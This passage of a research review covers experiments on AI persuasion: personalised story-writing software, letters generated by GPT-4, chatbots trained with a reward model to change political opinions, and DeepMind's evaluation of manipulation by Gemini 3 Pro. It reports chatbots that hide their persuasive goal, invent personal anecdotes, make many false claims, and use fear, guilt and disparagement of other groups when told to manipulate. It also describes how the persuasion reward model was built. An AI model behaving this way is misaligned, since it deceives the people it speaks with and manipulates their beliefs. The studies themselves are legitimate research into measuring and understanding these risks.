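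It is less clear that stories persuade better than plain facts. Rahmani and colleagues found no significant difference in the 14 comparisons between a story and a non-narrative message with the same content. Oschatz and Marker did find an advantage for stories on attitudes and intentions, and on behaviour after a delay, but not on beliefs. Both 2026 projects used text, and print may be a weak medium for persuasive stories. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, which combined 25 studies, found a small effect overall and no significant effect for printed stories.

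### Writing about a life that hasn't happened

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, start from the observation that people may not support policies against dangers they have never experienced. A film can show what a danger would do to somebody else. The As-If Machine has people write about what it would do to them, with four language-model agents helping:

1. The participant fills in a form about their circumstances, such as their daily routine or a health concern.
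2. The Initializer writes an opening in which the event begins to affect this person.
3. The Predictor works out what the event would do to their life.
4. The Storyteller combines the opening and the effects into a plot.
5. The participant continues the story from the opening. When they pause, the Autocompleter suggests the next few words, which they can accept by pressing Tab.

The participant sees the opening but not the plot, which guides the suggestions. The As-If Machine is therefore a kind of drama manager that offers phrases instead of events, and the participant can ignore all of them.

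In the first experiment, the participant rings a hospital and learns that the earliest appointment with a specialist is 14 months away. The researchers instructed the software to have the hospital's scheduler explain that the hospital used to train 20 specialists a year, but lost a federal grant and now trains 12. The participant's symptoms then get worse in ways that disrupt the Friday afternoon they described on the form. In the second experiment, a cyberattack on satellites disrupts everyday services such as card payments, phones and navigation.

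The software leaves participants to write about their own feelings. Early testers objected when they typed "I was" and the software finished the sentence with an emotion they didn't have, so the researchers restricted it to describing events. In the finished stories, the words "feel" and "worried" came disproportionately from the participants, and "street" and "kitchen" from the software. PACE had to predict what a player would find frightening, whereas the As-If Machine sets up a frightening situation and lets the participant work out what is frightening about it.

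### What changed

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the science story on 1,007 people in April 2026 and the satellite story on 894 in August. In each experiment, they randomly assigned people to three groups. The first spent six or seven minutes writing with the As-If Machine. The second read an expert-written story on the same broad topic, either one about a girl whose cancer is cured by immunotherapy or a NATO workshop's account of life after a satellite attack. The third used the As-If Machine to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours.

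Everyone then answered questions about policy and about how close the issue felt to their own lives. The table gives each group's average in standard deviations, where zero is the average for the whole experiment.

| | As-If Machine | Expert story | Unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding: closeness | 0.40 | 0.04 | −0.40 |
| Science funding: attitudes | 0.07 | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Satellite security: closeness | 0.42 | 0.04 | −0.47 |
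| Satellite security: attitudes | 0.40 | −0.14 | −0.26 |

The As-If Machine raised closeness more than the expert story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellite security. Compared with unrelated writing, the differences were 0.80 and 0.90. The result is fairly secure because it was similar across two topics, each tested with a large sample.

Effects on attitudes were less consistent. Attitudes to science funding shifted by 0.16 compared with the expert story and by 0.10 compared with unrelated writing, and the second difference was not statistically significant. For satellite security, the shifts were 0.54 and 0.67. On a scale from 0 to 100, willingness to vote against a candidate who would cut satellite security averaged 72 after the As-If Machine, 62 after the expert story and 58 after unrelated writing.

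The expert stories were a weak benchmark, since people who read about the girl with cancer ended up no more supportive of science funding than people who had written about celebrities or colours. Comparing the As-If Machine with unrelated writing is more informative, and closer to the comparison behind Rahmani and colleagues' average of 0.28 for attitudes. By that standard, on satellites the As-If Machine did much better than a typical film, and on science funding it probably did worse.

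Neither comparison shows that personalisation made the difference. The participant writes the As-If Machine's story, and its main character and events also differ from those in the expert's story. Ashkinaze and colleagues say they tested the intervention only as a whole. A useful extra group would use the same suggestions to write about a stranger who has to wait 14 months.

### Why satellites and not science?

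How much people already knew seems to be part of the explanation. Among participants who rated their familiarity with science funding at 1 or 2 out of 7, attitudes moved by 0.32 compared with the expert story and 0.21 compared with unrelated writing. Among the rest, the effect was close to zero. For satellites, attitudes again moved more among less familiar participants (0.68 and 0.84), but they also moved among the others (0.47 and 0.53). People who know little about a topic have the most to learn from such a story but are also the least able to judge its accuracy.

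Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that opinions on science funding were already settled. They counted 493 American news stories over two years that used the phrase "science funding", and 17 that mentioned satellite or space cybersecurity. Political ideology also explained more of the variation in views on science funding (3.9%) than on satellites (0.7%), though both shares were small.

However, the researchers had changed the questions as well as the topic. The science experiment measured attitudes with two questions. One asked how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade, which a story about future cuts gives people little reason to reconsider. The other asked what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health. The groups' averages were between 17% and 19%, but individual answers varied so widely that a small effect would have been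 hard to see. Because answers to both questions barely moved, the researchers couldn't tell whether the As-If Machine had failed or they had asked about the wrong things. For satellites, they used seven sliders covering importance, spending and voting.

Improving the questions was sensible, but it could account for some of the gap between 0.10 and 0.67. The researchers checked several other explanations, including the updated software and answers bunched at the top of the scale, and found little support for them. Settled opinions are a plausible explanation, and asking the same questions about both topics would test it properly.

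### Does feeling close change minds?

Ashkinaze and colleagues expected closeness to be the reason that attitudes changed. To examine this, they used mediation analysis, which divides a treatment's effect into a part that passes through some other variable and a part that doesn't:

total effect = (effect on closeness × link between closeness and attitudes) + direct effect

For satellites, the total effect compared with the expert story was 0.54, with 0.24 attributed to closeness and 0.31 to other influences, allowing for rounding. For science funding, the total effect compared with unrelated writing was 0.10, with 0.33 attributed to closeness and −0.23 to other influences. The science funding result is odd because the part attributed to closeness is more than three times the total effect, so something else would have to cancel most of it out. The story may have made the issue feel close while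 its implausible details put people off. But the link between closeness and attitudes may also partly reflect who the participants were, rather than an effect of closeness.

The analysis can't distinguish between these because the researchers randomly assigned the writing task, not the feeling of closeness. Someone with a chronic illness may feel close to medical research and support funding it, whatever they wrote that day. Attitudes could also affect closeness, if people who decide that an issue matters then describe it as relevant to their lives. Participants answered both sets of questions in one sitting, and some were nearly the same. For example, the satellite experiment counted relevance to one's own life as closeness and personal importance as an attitude.

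The researchers calculated how strong a hidden common cause of closeness and attitudes would have to be to remove the effect through closeness. It would have to make the unexplained parts of the two correlate at about 0.40 for science funding and about 0.6 for satellites. A causal role for closeness is therefore quite possible, especially for satellites, but not established.

Absorption in the story seems to have mattered less than feeling close to the issue. People who read about the girl with cancer rated the story's emotional effect at 4.57 out of 7, compared with 4.02 for people who wrote about their own delayed appointment. But the people who wrote felt closer to the issue and were slightly more supportive of funding.

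### Who controls the story?

The As-If Machine is the closest system yet to the kitchen scene, in which software uses what it knows about a player to change a vote. It uses personal details, is meant to influence political opinion, and steers the story towards a plot that the writer can't see. One of its design principles is to leave the policy argument unstated so that people argue against it less.

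Participants, however, had agreed to take part in research, and the researchers told them the general scenario beforehand. Ashkinaze and colleagues also argue that writing a story is safer than passively reading one, because people can reject the suggestions. Participants accepted 4,068 of the 23,496 suggestions.

But two of their results suggest that this protection is limited. Participants who accepted more of the software's text did not end up with different attitudes from those who accepted less, and the correlation between how much control participants felt over the story and their attitudes was only 0.04. These are only correlations, but they make sense if much of the steering happens before the writing begins. Someone who rejects every suggestion still has to write about a 14-month wait that a hospital scheduler has blamed on a lost grant.

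The accounts of manipulation support a mixed verdict on these stories. On Noggle's account, much depends on whether the danger is realistic. Some participants doubted that anyone would wait 14 months, or that funding cuts would be the reason. Although attitudes moved most in the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint there, with 29 of 78 substantive criticisms. But the satellite story also gave people real information. Several noticed that they never carry cash and would be stuck if card payments failed. One wrote, "I realized that a lot of what I use works on these systems." On Klenk's account, helping people see such reasons counts in a method's favour, provided the designer chose it for that purpose.

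A less scrupulous operator could keep the software and drop the safeguards. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that whoever runs the system chooses the scenario and how strongly to steer, and could make an invented danger feel personal. The technique is also cheap to run, since their second experiment used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model much less capable than the best available by then.

Even accurate details can mislead people. In *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026), participants estimated how likely each of two suspects was to have committed a series of thefts. Some clues named a suspect. Others described the investigation and were equally likely whoever was guilty, so they should not have changed anyone's estimate. About 37% of participants fitted a pattern of going back to 50–50 after these irrelevant clues, as though they had forgotten the earlier evidence. The share fell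 to 22% when the same puzzle involved coloured balls, and to 9% when a message of "no new information" replaced each irrelevant clue in the theft story.

The experiment used a puzzle with known odds, so its result may not carry over to politics. Still, it suggests that someone could weaken a well-founded belief by adding vivid details that are true but irrelevant, and a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with any of them. A language model can produce as many such details as someone wants.

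### Letters from 2050

The other project, a preregistered online experiment reported in 2026, involved only reading. American parents could open two descriptions of 2050. The public had supported climate policy in one and rejected it in the other. The control group got the descriptions as bullet-point reports, while two other groups got them as letters written by GPT-4. One group's letters came from an unnamed person living in 2050, and the other group's appeared to come from their own child, now grown up.

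At the end, the parents could keep a 50-cent bonus or donate it to a tree-planting charity.

| | Factual report | Letter from a stranger | Letter from own child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy with people in 2050 (1–7) | 5.28 | 5.90 | 5.81 |
| Likelihood of the better future (1–7) | 4.70 | 4.29 | 4.40 |
| Support for climate policy (1–7) | 5.78 | 5.78 | 5.73 |
| Donated the bonus | 46% | 50% | 51% |

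The letters clearly increased empathy but had no detectable effect on policy support or donations. Making the writer the parent's own child added nothing to any of these outcomes, including empathy.

However, the letters were only lightly personalised. The child's letter included a name, an age and a city, opened with a greeting such as "Dear dad" and mentioned a wedding, but was otherwise nearly identical to the stranger's. The As-If Machine personalised more, building its plot around each participant's health and routine, so the letters don't show that fuller personalisation would fail.

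A rough calculation from the averages rules out a gain in policy support of more than about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale, though support was already high, which left limited room for improvement. The effect on donations is much less certain. The child's letter was four percentage points ahead of the report, but the data are compatible with anything from a two-point fall to a ten-point rise.

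The control group read about the same two futures, so the experiment compared a story with facts. Rahmani and colleagues found little difference in that kind of comparison, while the As-If Machine's largest effects came from comparisons with people who had read nothing about the topic. The letters might have seemed more persuasive if the control group had read something unrelated.

The letters may also have worked against their purpose. Parents who read them thought the better future less likely, perhaps because the gloomy letter was as vivid as the hopeful one. An exploratory analysis found the same pattern of offsetting effects as the science experiment. The stranger's letter raised empathy by 0.63 points, and each extra point of empathy went with 0.52 points more policy support, which implies a gain of 0.63 × 0.52 = 0.33 points. The same model gives a direct effect of −0.31, which cancels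 nearly all of that gain. Anyone who had measured only empathy, and knew that empathetic people support climate policy, would have concluded that the letters increased support.

### The parents who didn't open both letters

The analysis also left out the nearly one-third of parents who didn't open both scenarios, leaving 1,654 of 2,422. Of these, about 660 got the report, 515 got the stranger's letters and 480 got the child's. If the three groups started with about 807 parents each, the analysis kept 82%, 64% and 59% of them, respectively.

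Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start. Choosing whom to analyse by what they did afterwards can undo this, because the material itself may influence who stays. Suppose half the parents in each group care strongly about the climate and would rate their policy support at 7, while the other half would rate it at 5. The true average is 6. If 80% of both kinds open both reports, the control group's average is still 6. But suppose the letters keep 90% of the keen parents and only 30% of the others. The average among those who remain is then

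(0.9 × 7 + 0.3 × 5) ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 6.5

The letters appear to have raised support by half a point without changing anyone's mind. The error could also go the other way, hiding a real effect if keen parents left because they felt the letters told them nothing new.

The parents who remained were similar across the three groups in politics, education, income and gender, but the groups could still differ in something nobody measured, such as patience or interest in the subject. The published robustness checks adjust for known characteristics, so they don't solve this problem. The usual remedy is to compare all 2,422 parents by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they opened everything. That would give a fairer estimate of the effect of sending the letters, but it needs answers from the parents who left one scenario unopened.

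Ashkinaze and colleagues also excluded some people after assignment, for reasons such as technical errors or finishing too quickly. Their groups ended up almost equal in size, so uneven exclusions are less of a worry there, though the people who remained could still differ between groups.

### Feeling, belief and action

The two projects suggest that a change in what people feel does not reliably predict what they will think or do. The letters increased empathy without changing opinions. The As-If Machine made two issues feel equally close but changed opinions much more on one than on the other.

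Other tests of AI-written stories fit this pattern. Quan, Olalere and colleagues (2026), in *When a Story Feels Like Mine*, gave 31 older adults health stories, some based on the reader's difficulties with habits such as exercise. Readers rated the personalised stories 0.58 points more relevant and 0.40 points more relatable on a 7-point scale. Their empathy with the narrator did not reliably increase, and the researchers did not measure whether they exercised more. The tailoring in *Argumentation-Based Person-Tailored Storytelling for Older Adults* was coarser, because participants picked which of five invented people was most like them.

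Quan and colleagues presented their stories as posts by other older adults, without saying that software had written them or adapted them to the reader. Only eight of the 29 people they interviewed explicitly identified the personalisation. One of them said it was "like someone was looking at my brain at my problems". The stories were benign, but the study shows how easily a tailored story can pass for a stranger's experience.

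Stories can also improve how people see their opponents without changing their own position. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn 2,480 comments about school rezoning into first-person stories. In an experiment, stories based mainly on experiences received more respect and trust than stories based mainly on opinions. Participants' views on diversity in education did not change.

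*The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. Actions are even harder to change. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), a study of climate messages in 63 countries, found that writing a letter to a future generation could increase policy support. But none of the messages it tested increased tree planting, according to Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024).

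Minutes after participants finished writing, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them how they intended to vote. Effects measured that soon may not last. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) describes two studies in which conversations with ChatGPT reduced scepticism about climate change. In one, about 36% of the effect remained after a month, and in the other, the effect disappeared within two weeks. Those were conversations rather than stories, and Rahmani and colleagues found that the effects of films and broadcasts often persist, so it is unclear whether the As-If Machine's effects would last. Asking its participants the same questions a month later, and inviting them to sign a real petition, would show whether their answers had changed lastingly and whether they were willing to act on them.

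## Training chatbots to change political opinions

Ashkinaze and colleagues measured people's opinions after the story, and their software did not learn from the answers. But a system can also be trained to change those opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, trained software on tens of thousands of political conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then let it choose the replies in new conversations. Their three experiments covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 policy positions. The conversations weren't fiction, but the software worked much like a drama manager, except that it chose replies to change beliefs rather than to fit an author's idea of a good story.

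### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Each participant rated a policy, such as cutting the UK's carbon emissions to zero by 2050, on three scales from 0 to 100, and wrote down their reasons. They then chatted with a language model, for seven turns and nine minutes on average, and rated the policy again. The model had instructions to win support for the policy without telling participants that this was its goal. A control group chatted about something unrelated, such as dogs or working from home. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' final ratings, in points.

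After the first experiment, the researchers used 56,283 of its conversations to build a reward model, a second program that scores the chatbot's replies. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers cut each conversation into partial ones: the first turn, the first two turns, and so on.
2. From these the reward model learned to predict, at any turn, how far the participant's opinion would have moved by the end.
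3. In a new conversation, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies to each message from the participant.
4. The reward model scored every draft, and the software sent the one with the highest score.

Suppose a participant writes that net zero will make heating unaffordable. One draft reply expresses sympathy (predicted effect: 5 points), another describes a pensioner with a new heat pump (6 points), and a third cites the falling price of wind power (8 points). The participant sees only the third. When she answers, the software drafts and scores 12 more replies.

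Nelson and Mateas's manager for *Anchorhead* chose its actions in much the same way, but the author had written both the actions and the scoring rules, so anyone could read the rules to see what it was designed to achieve. Here the language model writes the options, and the scores come from patterns in earlier conversations that nobody has written down.

Replacing the 12 draft replies with 12 draft scenes would turn this system into a drama manager. The training data would be hard to collect, because someone would have to ask tens of thousands of players for their opinions before and after a story. A game's owner already records purchases and hours played, so training a reward model to pick scenes that increase those would be much easier.

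### How much the training added

The reward model added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3 on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The effect of the smallest model it was tried on, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points, about the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

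On leading commercial models, the reward model added an average of 0.63 points to an effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts resemble one another, so the reward model has less to choose between. All the drafts in a conversation also followed the same persuasion strategy, so a reward model that could switch strategies might do better.

OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o affected its persuasiveness more than this targeted training did. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. Outsiders may not know which change was responsible. The experiments ended in May 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models.

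A month after the first experiment, participants who had talked with GPT-4o still showed between 36% and 42% of the original shift. The paper's supplement also reports results for participants who read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation. The message initially moved them by 6.1 points, compared with 8.8 for the conversation. After a month, the effects were 3.0 points for the message and 3.2 for the conversation, so the conversation's advantage had almost vanished, though both of the later estimates are uncertain by a point or more.

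### Facts against stories

The researchers also gave the models one of eight instructions at random. The plain instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. The table shows how the other seven compared with it on average across all three experiments, and the number of checkable factual claims per conversation in the third experiment.

| Instruction | Points compared with plain | Claims per conversation |
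|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mix any of the strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Argue as in a debate | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Point to what other people think | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Plain | 0 | 4.3 |
| Appeal to the participant's moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Listen at length before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

Asking for facts raised the total effect from 8.34 points to 10.60. Storytelling made no detectable difference, and the sample was large enough to rule out an advantage of more than about half a point over the plain instruction. Conversations with stories still moved people by about 8.3 points, as much as when the models chose their own approach.

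Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that conversations are persuasive because they are packed with information. Instructions that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, but the estimated correlation of 0.77 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. The instruction to point to what other people think produced nearly three times as many claims as the plain instruction but no more persuasion, so what the claims are about probably matters too.

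Better evidence comes from an experiment in *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested how well chatbots reduce belief in conspiracy theories with and without facts. A chatbot told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments lowered belief by 3.81 points. One that could use facts and counterarguments, but was not told to persuade, lowered it by 11.62 points. Facts are obviously useful against a conspiracy theory, but they may be less effective in a dispute about values.

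Stories seem to work better for people arguing with one another. *ARGUS* (2026) analysed 963,253 comments from online arguments and found that those containing a story had 86% higher odds of changing the other person's mind, after allowing for length and differences between authors. If 2% of comments without a story succeeded, about 3.7% of those with one would. But commenters choose when to tell a story, and may do so mainly when they have a good one.

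The storytelling instruction asked the chatbots for "authentic personal experiences" and told them to describe someone they had recently spoken to online. The chatbots had no such experiences, so they had to invent the person to follow the instruction. On Noggle's account, this comes close to plain manipulation, because the story has more weight if the participant falsely believes it happened. By contrast, a player who hears the same story from Ines knows that she is a character.

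### More claims, more errors

Much of the information the chatbots gave was wrong, which weakens the case that persuading people with it was not manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web access rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, after checking a sample of its ratings against those of two professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. At nearly 28 claims per conversation, it would have made about ten inaccurate ones in a few minutes. Grok-3's accuracy fell from 73% under the other instructions to 45% when it was told to use facts.

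The researchers also picked the combinations of model, training and instruction that they predicted would be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had initially disagreed with the policy. About 30% of the claims these chatbots made were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

The errors may be a by-product of producing so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. Even if 18 true claims changed a participant's mind, she may also have come to believe ten false ones.

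Klenk's account of manipulation fits the reward model unusually well. The reward model chose each reply for its predicted effect on opinion, and nothing in the selection favoured true reasons. On open models, it increased the number of claims, which looks like giving people more reasons, but the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. The case is less clear under Susser and colleagues' account. The models concealed their goal, which the researchers explained only afterwards, but a participant who had just rated a policy could easily guess why a chatbot kept defending it.

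### Does it help to know the person?

Yu and Riedl's manager depended on information about what each player liked. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of giving a chatbot similar information. They put the participant's initial rating and reasons into its instructions, trained it on conversations that included such details, and gave the details to the reward model. The training data also covered age, education, party and other characteristics. Together these methods added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no single test showed a gain of more than one point.

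*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* explains that tailoring helps only if people respond differently to the same message. If the same argument for net zero works best on nearly everybody, a profile of the listener adds little. The small gain from tailoring suggests that this is mostly true of political arguments.

But the comparison understates how much the chatbots tailored their messages, because even a chatbot without a profile can respond to what the participant types. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), all four models tested got higher ratings for tailoring their messages than for building rapport, even with a plain instruction. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of knowing about someone beforehand, beyond what the chatbot learns during the conversation.

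Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reached a more worrying conclusion in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. Across seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychology were significantly more influential than unmatched ones. In the first study, an earlier model wrote pairs of iPhone adverts, such as one for outgoing people and one for reserved people, and participants said which they found more effective. More extraverted people preferred the advert for outgoing people. Matching also worked for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness.

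In a repeat with 471 people, a participant who was one standard deviation more extraverted favoured the matching advert by 0.29 standard deviations. The preferences didn't weaken significantly when the researchers told people that an AI had tailored the adverts to personality. This suggests that disclosure may offer little protection, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

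These figures can't be compared with the 0.43 points because they measure which advert people preferred, not whether they changed their minds. The alternative was also an advert aimed at the opposite personality, which may be worse than a good general one. The later studies used other measures. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found that people rated real political adverts as more persuasive when the adverts suited their personality, but it too measured ratings of the adverts rather than changes in opinion.

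An earlier experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from tailoring political messages to ten demographic facts. Teeny and Matz objected that facts such as age and race are much cruder than psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered that those facts strongly shape political attitudes and that campaigns can obtain them, but agreed that richer data might work better. The 2025 experiments used richer data, including people's own reasons for their views, but no personality test, so they only partly answer the objection.

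Work from 2026 hasn't settled whether tailoring a political message to its recipient makes it more persuasive. *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI*, a review, holds that the evidence for tailoring has become stronger since the early doubts. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that some studies find gains, while large ones find little beyond what a strong general message achieves. A fair test would compare a message matched to someone's personality with the best general message, and measure opinions before and after.

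An adaptive story could supply the missing psychological data. Over several hours, a game can record what a player fears, whom she trusts and what she gives up for them, which is more than was known about any participant in these experiments.

### From opinions to signatures

A story may be able to steer decisions without changing opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Giving facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, raising the share by 16.2 points. A combination of all the strategies, which included stirring emotions and asking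 for small commitments first, raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

Strategies that changed attitudes more did not produce more signatures. A moderate link would have been easy to miss, because there were only eight strategies and they produced fairly similar numbers of signatures. But the researchers also found that attitudes moved mostly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. In the lighthouse story, a player who has always wanted to keep the coastguard station might vote out of sorrow for Ines, without learning any new facts about the station.

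### A nine-minute chat and a long story

These results don't show that fiction is a weak way to persuade. The chatbots told brief anecdotes in the middle of an argument, to people who had just written down their reasons for holding a view and so had counterarguments ready. Nobody measured narrative transportation, and a few minutes may be too short to produce much of it. Hackenburg and colleagues add that stories may work less well when they come from an AI, for instance if people think it has less empathy. They also say their results don't show that storytelling is less effective in general. A player who has spent six hours with Ines is in a very different position from these participants, and the As-If Machine's results on satellite security suggest that taking part in a story can change opinions a good deal.

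To compare interactive stories with chatbot arguments properly, researchers could give two groups the same facts about coastguard stations, one through a long interactive story and the other through a chatbot's arguments. A third group would play the story without those facts.

The researchers also paid participants to talk about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues think the main obstacle to using such chatbots outside a survey is that few people would choose to have a long, demanding political conversation with one. Good games don't have this problem, because people already pay to play them for hours.

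## Measuring manipulation: Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured how far chatbots moved people's opinions and how often they used guilt or fear to do it. Hackenburg and colleagues had measured the first but not the second. The nine experiments at Google DeepMind involved 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, about two-thirds of whom talked with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. Telling the model to manipulate people made it use manipulative techniques more than three times as often, but usually made little difference to what people then believed or did.

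### Process and outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two ways manipulation can do harm. Suppose a chatbot exaggerates the dangers of poor sleep to frighten a woman into buying tablets. The attempt is a process harm even if she ignores it, because it fails to respect her ability to decide for herself. An outcome harm occurs only if she buys the tablets and they are bad for her.

The researchers measured process harm by propensity, meaning the share of the model's replies that contained a manipulative technique. They measured outcome harm by efficacy, meaning how much more often people changed their beliefs or behaviour than a control group did.

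Efficacy is a loose measure of harm. It includes people who changed their minds because they heard a good argument, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy". It also includes harmless changes, since the researchers could not ethically lead participants into real danger.

### Conversations, cards and bonuses

Each combination of country and subject had its own experiment. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated a proposal such as ending federal funding for American public broadcasters. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works quickly but leaves some people groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

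The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

- Explicit steering: the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use manipulative techniques.
- Non-explicit steering: the model had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent information.
- Control: there was no chatbot, and participants turned over cards that favoured one side.

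The experiments therefore compare a one-sided conversation with one-sided reading, and don't show how either compares with no information at all.

Participants gave their view again after at least five exchanges with the model or after reading the cards. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if the participant had started out neutral or on the side being promoted and then moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who began at 60 had to reach 80. They counted a belief as flipped if the participant had started on the other side and crossed the midpoint. A move from 49 to 51 is therefore a flip, but a move from 5 to 45 is not counted.

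Participants could then act on their views. In the policy experiments they could sign a petition and give some of a $3 bonus to a civic organisation. In finance they could ask to see an adviser and stake an extra $1 on their chosen investments, which could double, stay the same or lose half its value. In health they could ask to see an adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The organisations, funds and supplements didn't exist, but participants believed their own money was at stake.

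### Results by subject and country

The percentages below come from the study's published counts, with the three countries combined.

| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
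| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these comparisons as odds ratios. In finance, 327 people flipped under explicit steering and 175 did not, odds of 1.87. Among those who read the cards, 153 flipped and 282 did not, odds of 0.54. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3.4. The ratio was 2.1 for policy and 1.4 for health. Under non-explicit steering, the health ratio fell to 0.79, which was not significantly different from 1.

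DeepMind concludes that the model was least effective on health relative to the cards, but the health cards were unusually persuasive. They strengthened the preferences of 58% of eligible people, compared with 17% for the finance cards. Under explicit steering, the model strengthened more people's views on health (59%) than on finance (49%). The health cards took the form of reviews by people who had tried the supplements, which participants may have trusted more than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

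The model also seems to have handled health conversations poorly. Under non-explicit steering, people rated its knowledge of health at 2.78 out of 5, compared with 4.06 for finance and 4.32 for policy, and they found it more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on health may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. A model without those guardrails might do better, so these results are weak evidence that people's health choices are hard to influence.

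The effects on behaviour were smaller than those on belief. More people staked their bonus after talking with the model, but the stake could either double or halve, so it was not obviously a bad bet. More people also signed petitions, but a signature counted only if the petition took the model's side, and the software offered each person the petition that matched their final view. A model that won more people to its side would therefore collect more signatures even if it made nobody more willing to sign. Differences in donations and supplement trials were not statistically significant.

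Results in India differed significantly from those in the US or UK in 22 of 24 comparisons, while results in the US and UK differed from each other in five of 12. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely to sign up or pay for something, but fewer strengthened their beliefs. On policy, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their beliefs and to donate.

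These comparisons combine all three groups, including the people who only read cards. They show that people in different countries responded differently to the experiments, but not that one country's people are easier for an AI to manipulate. Participants also considered different policies in each country, such as farm subsidies in India and public broadcasting in the US.

### Which techniques the model used

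To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model check each of Gemini's replies for eight techniques:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- disparaging or unfairly blaming another group ("othering and maligning")
- casting doubt on people or institutions around the participant
- casting doubt on the participant's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

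They did this only for the policy conversations, where they had checked the judge's accuracy. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The most common techniques were appeals to fear, disparaging another group and appeals to guilt, so the model relied heavily on emotion.

These rates are approximate. The judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples, but on difficult ones, which were replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with ordinary people's labels only 57% of the time. Experts agreed with ordinary people no more than chance would produce, scoring −0.046 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts and the judge scored 0.15. People evidently find it hard to say where a legitimate warning becomes an appeal to fear.

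Conversations containing appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs and behaviour in the direction the model was pushing. Conversations in which the model disparaged a group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the participant were more likely to change beliefs. But the model may have appealed to fear because participants were already resisting. The researchers also tested many combinations without correcting for chance findings. To find out whether appeals to fear backfire, they would have to assign them to conversations at random.

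### Does more manipulation mean more success?

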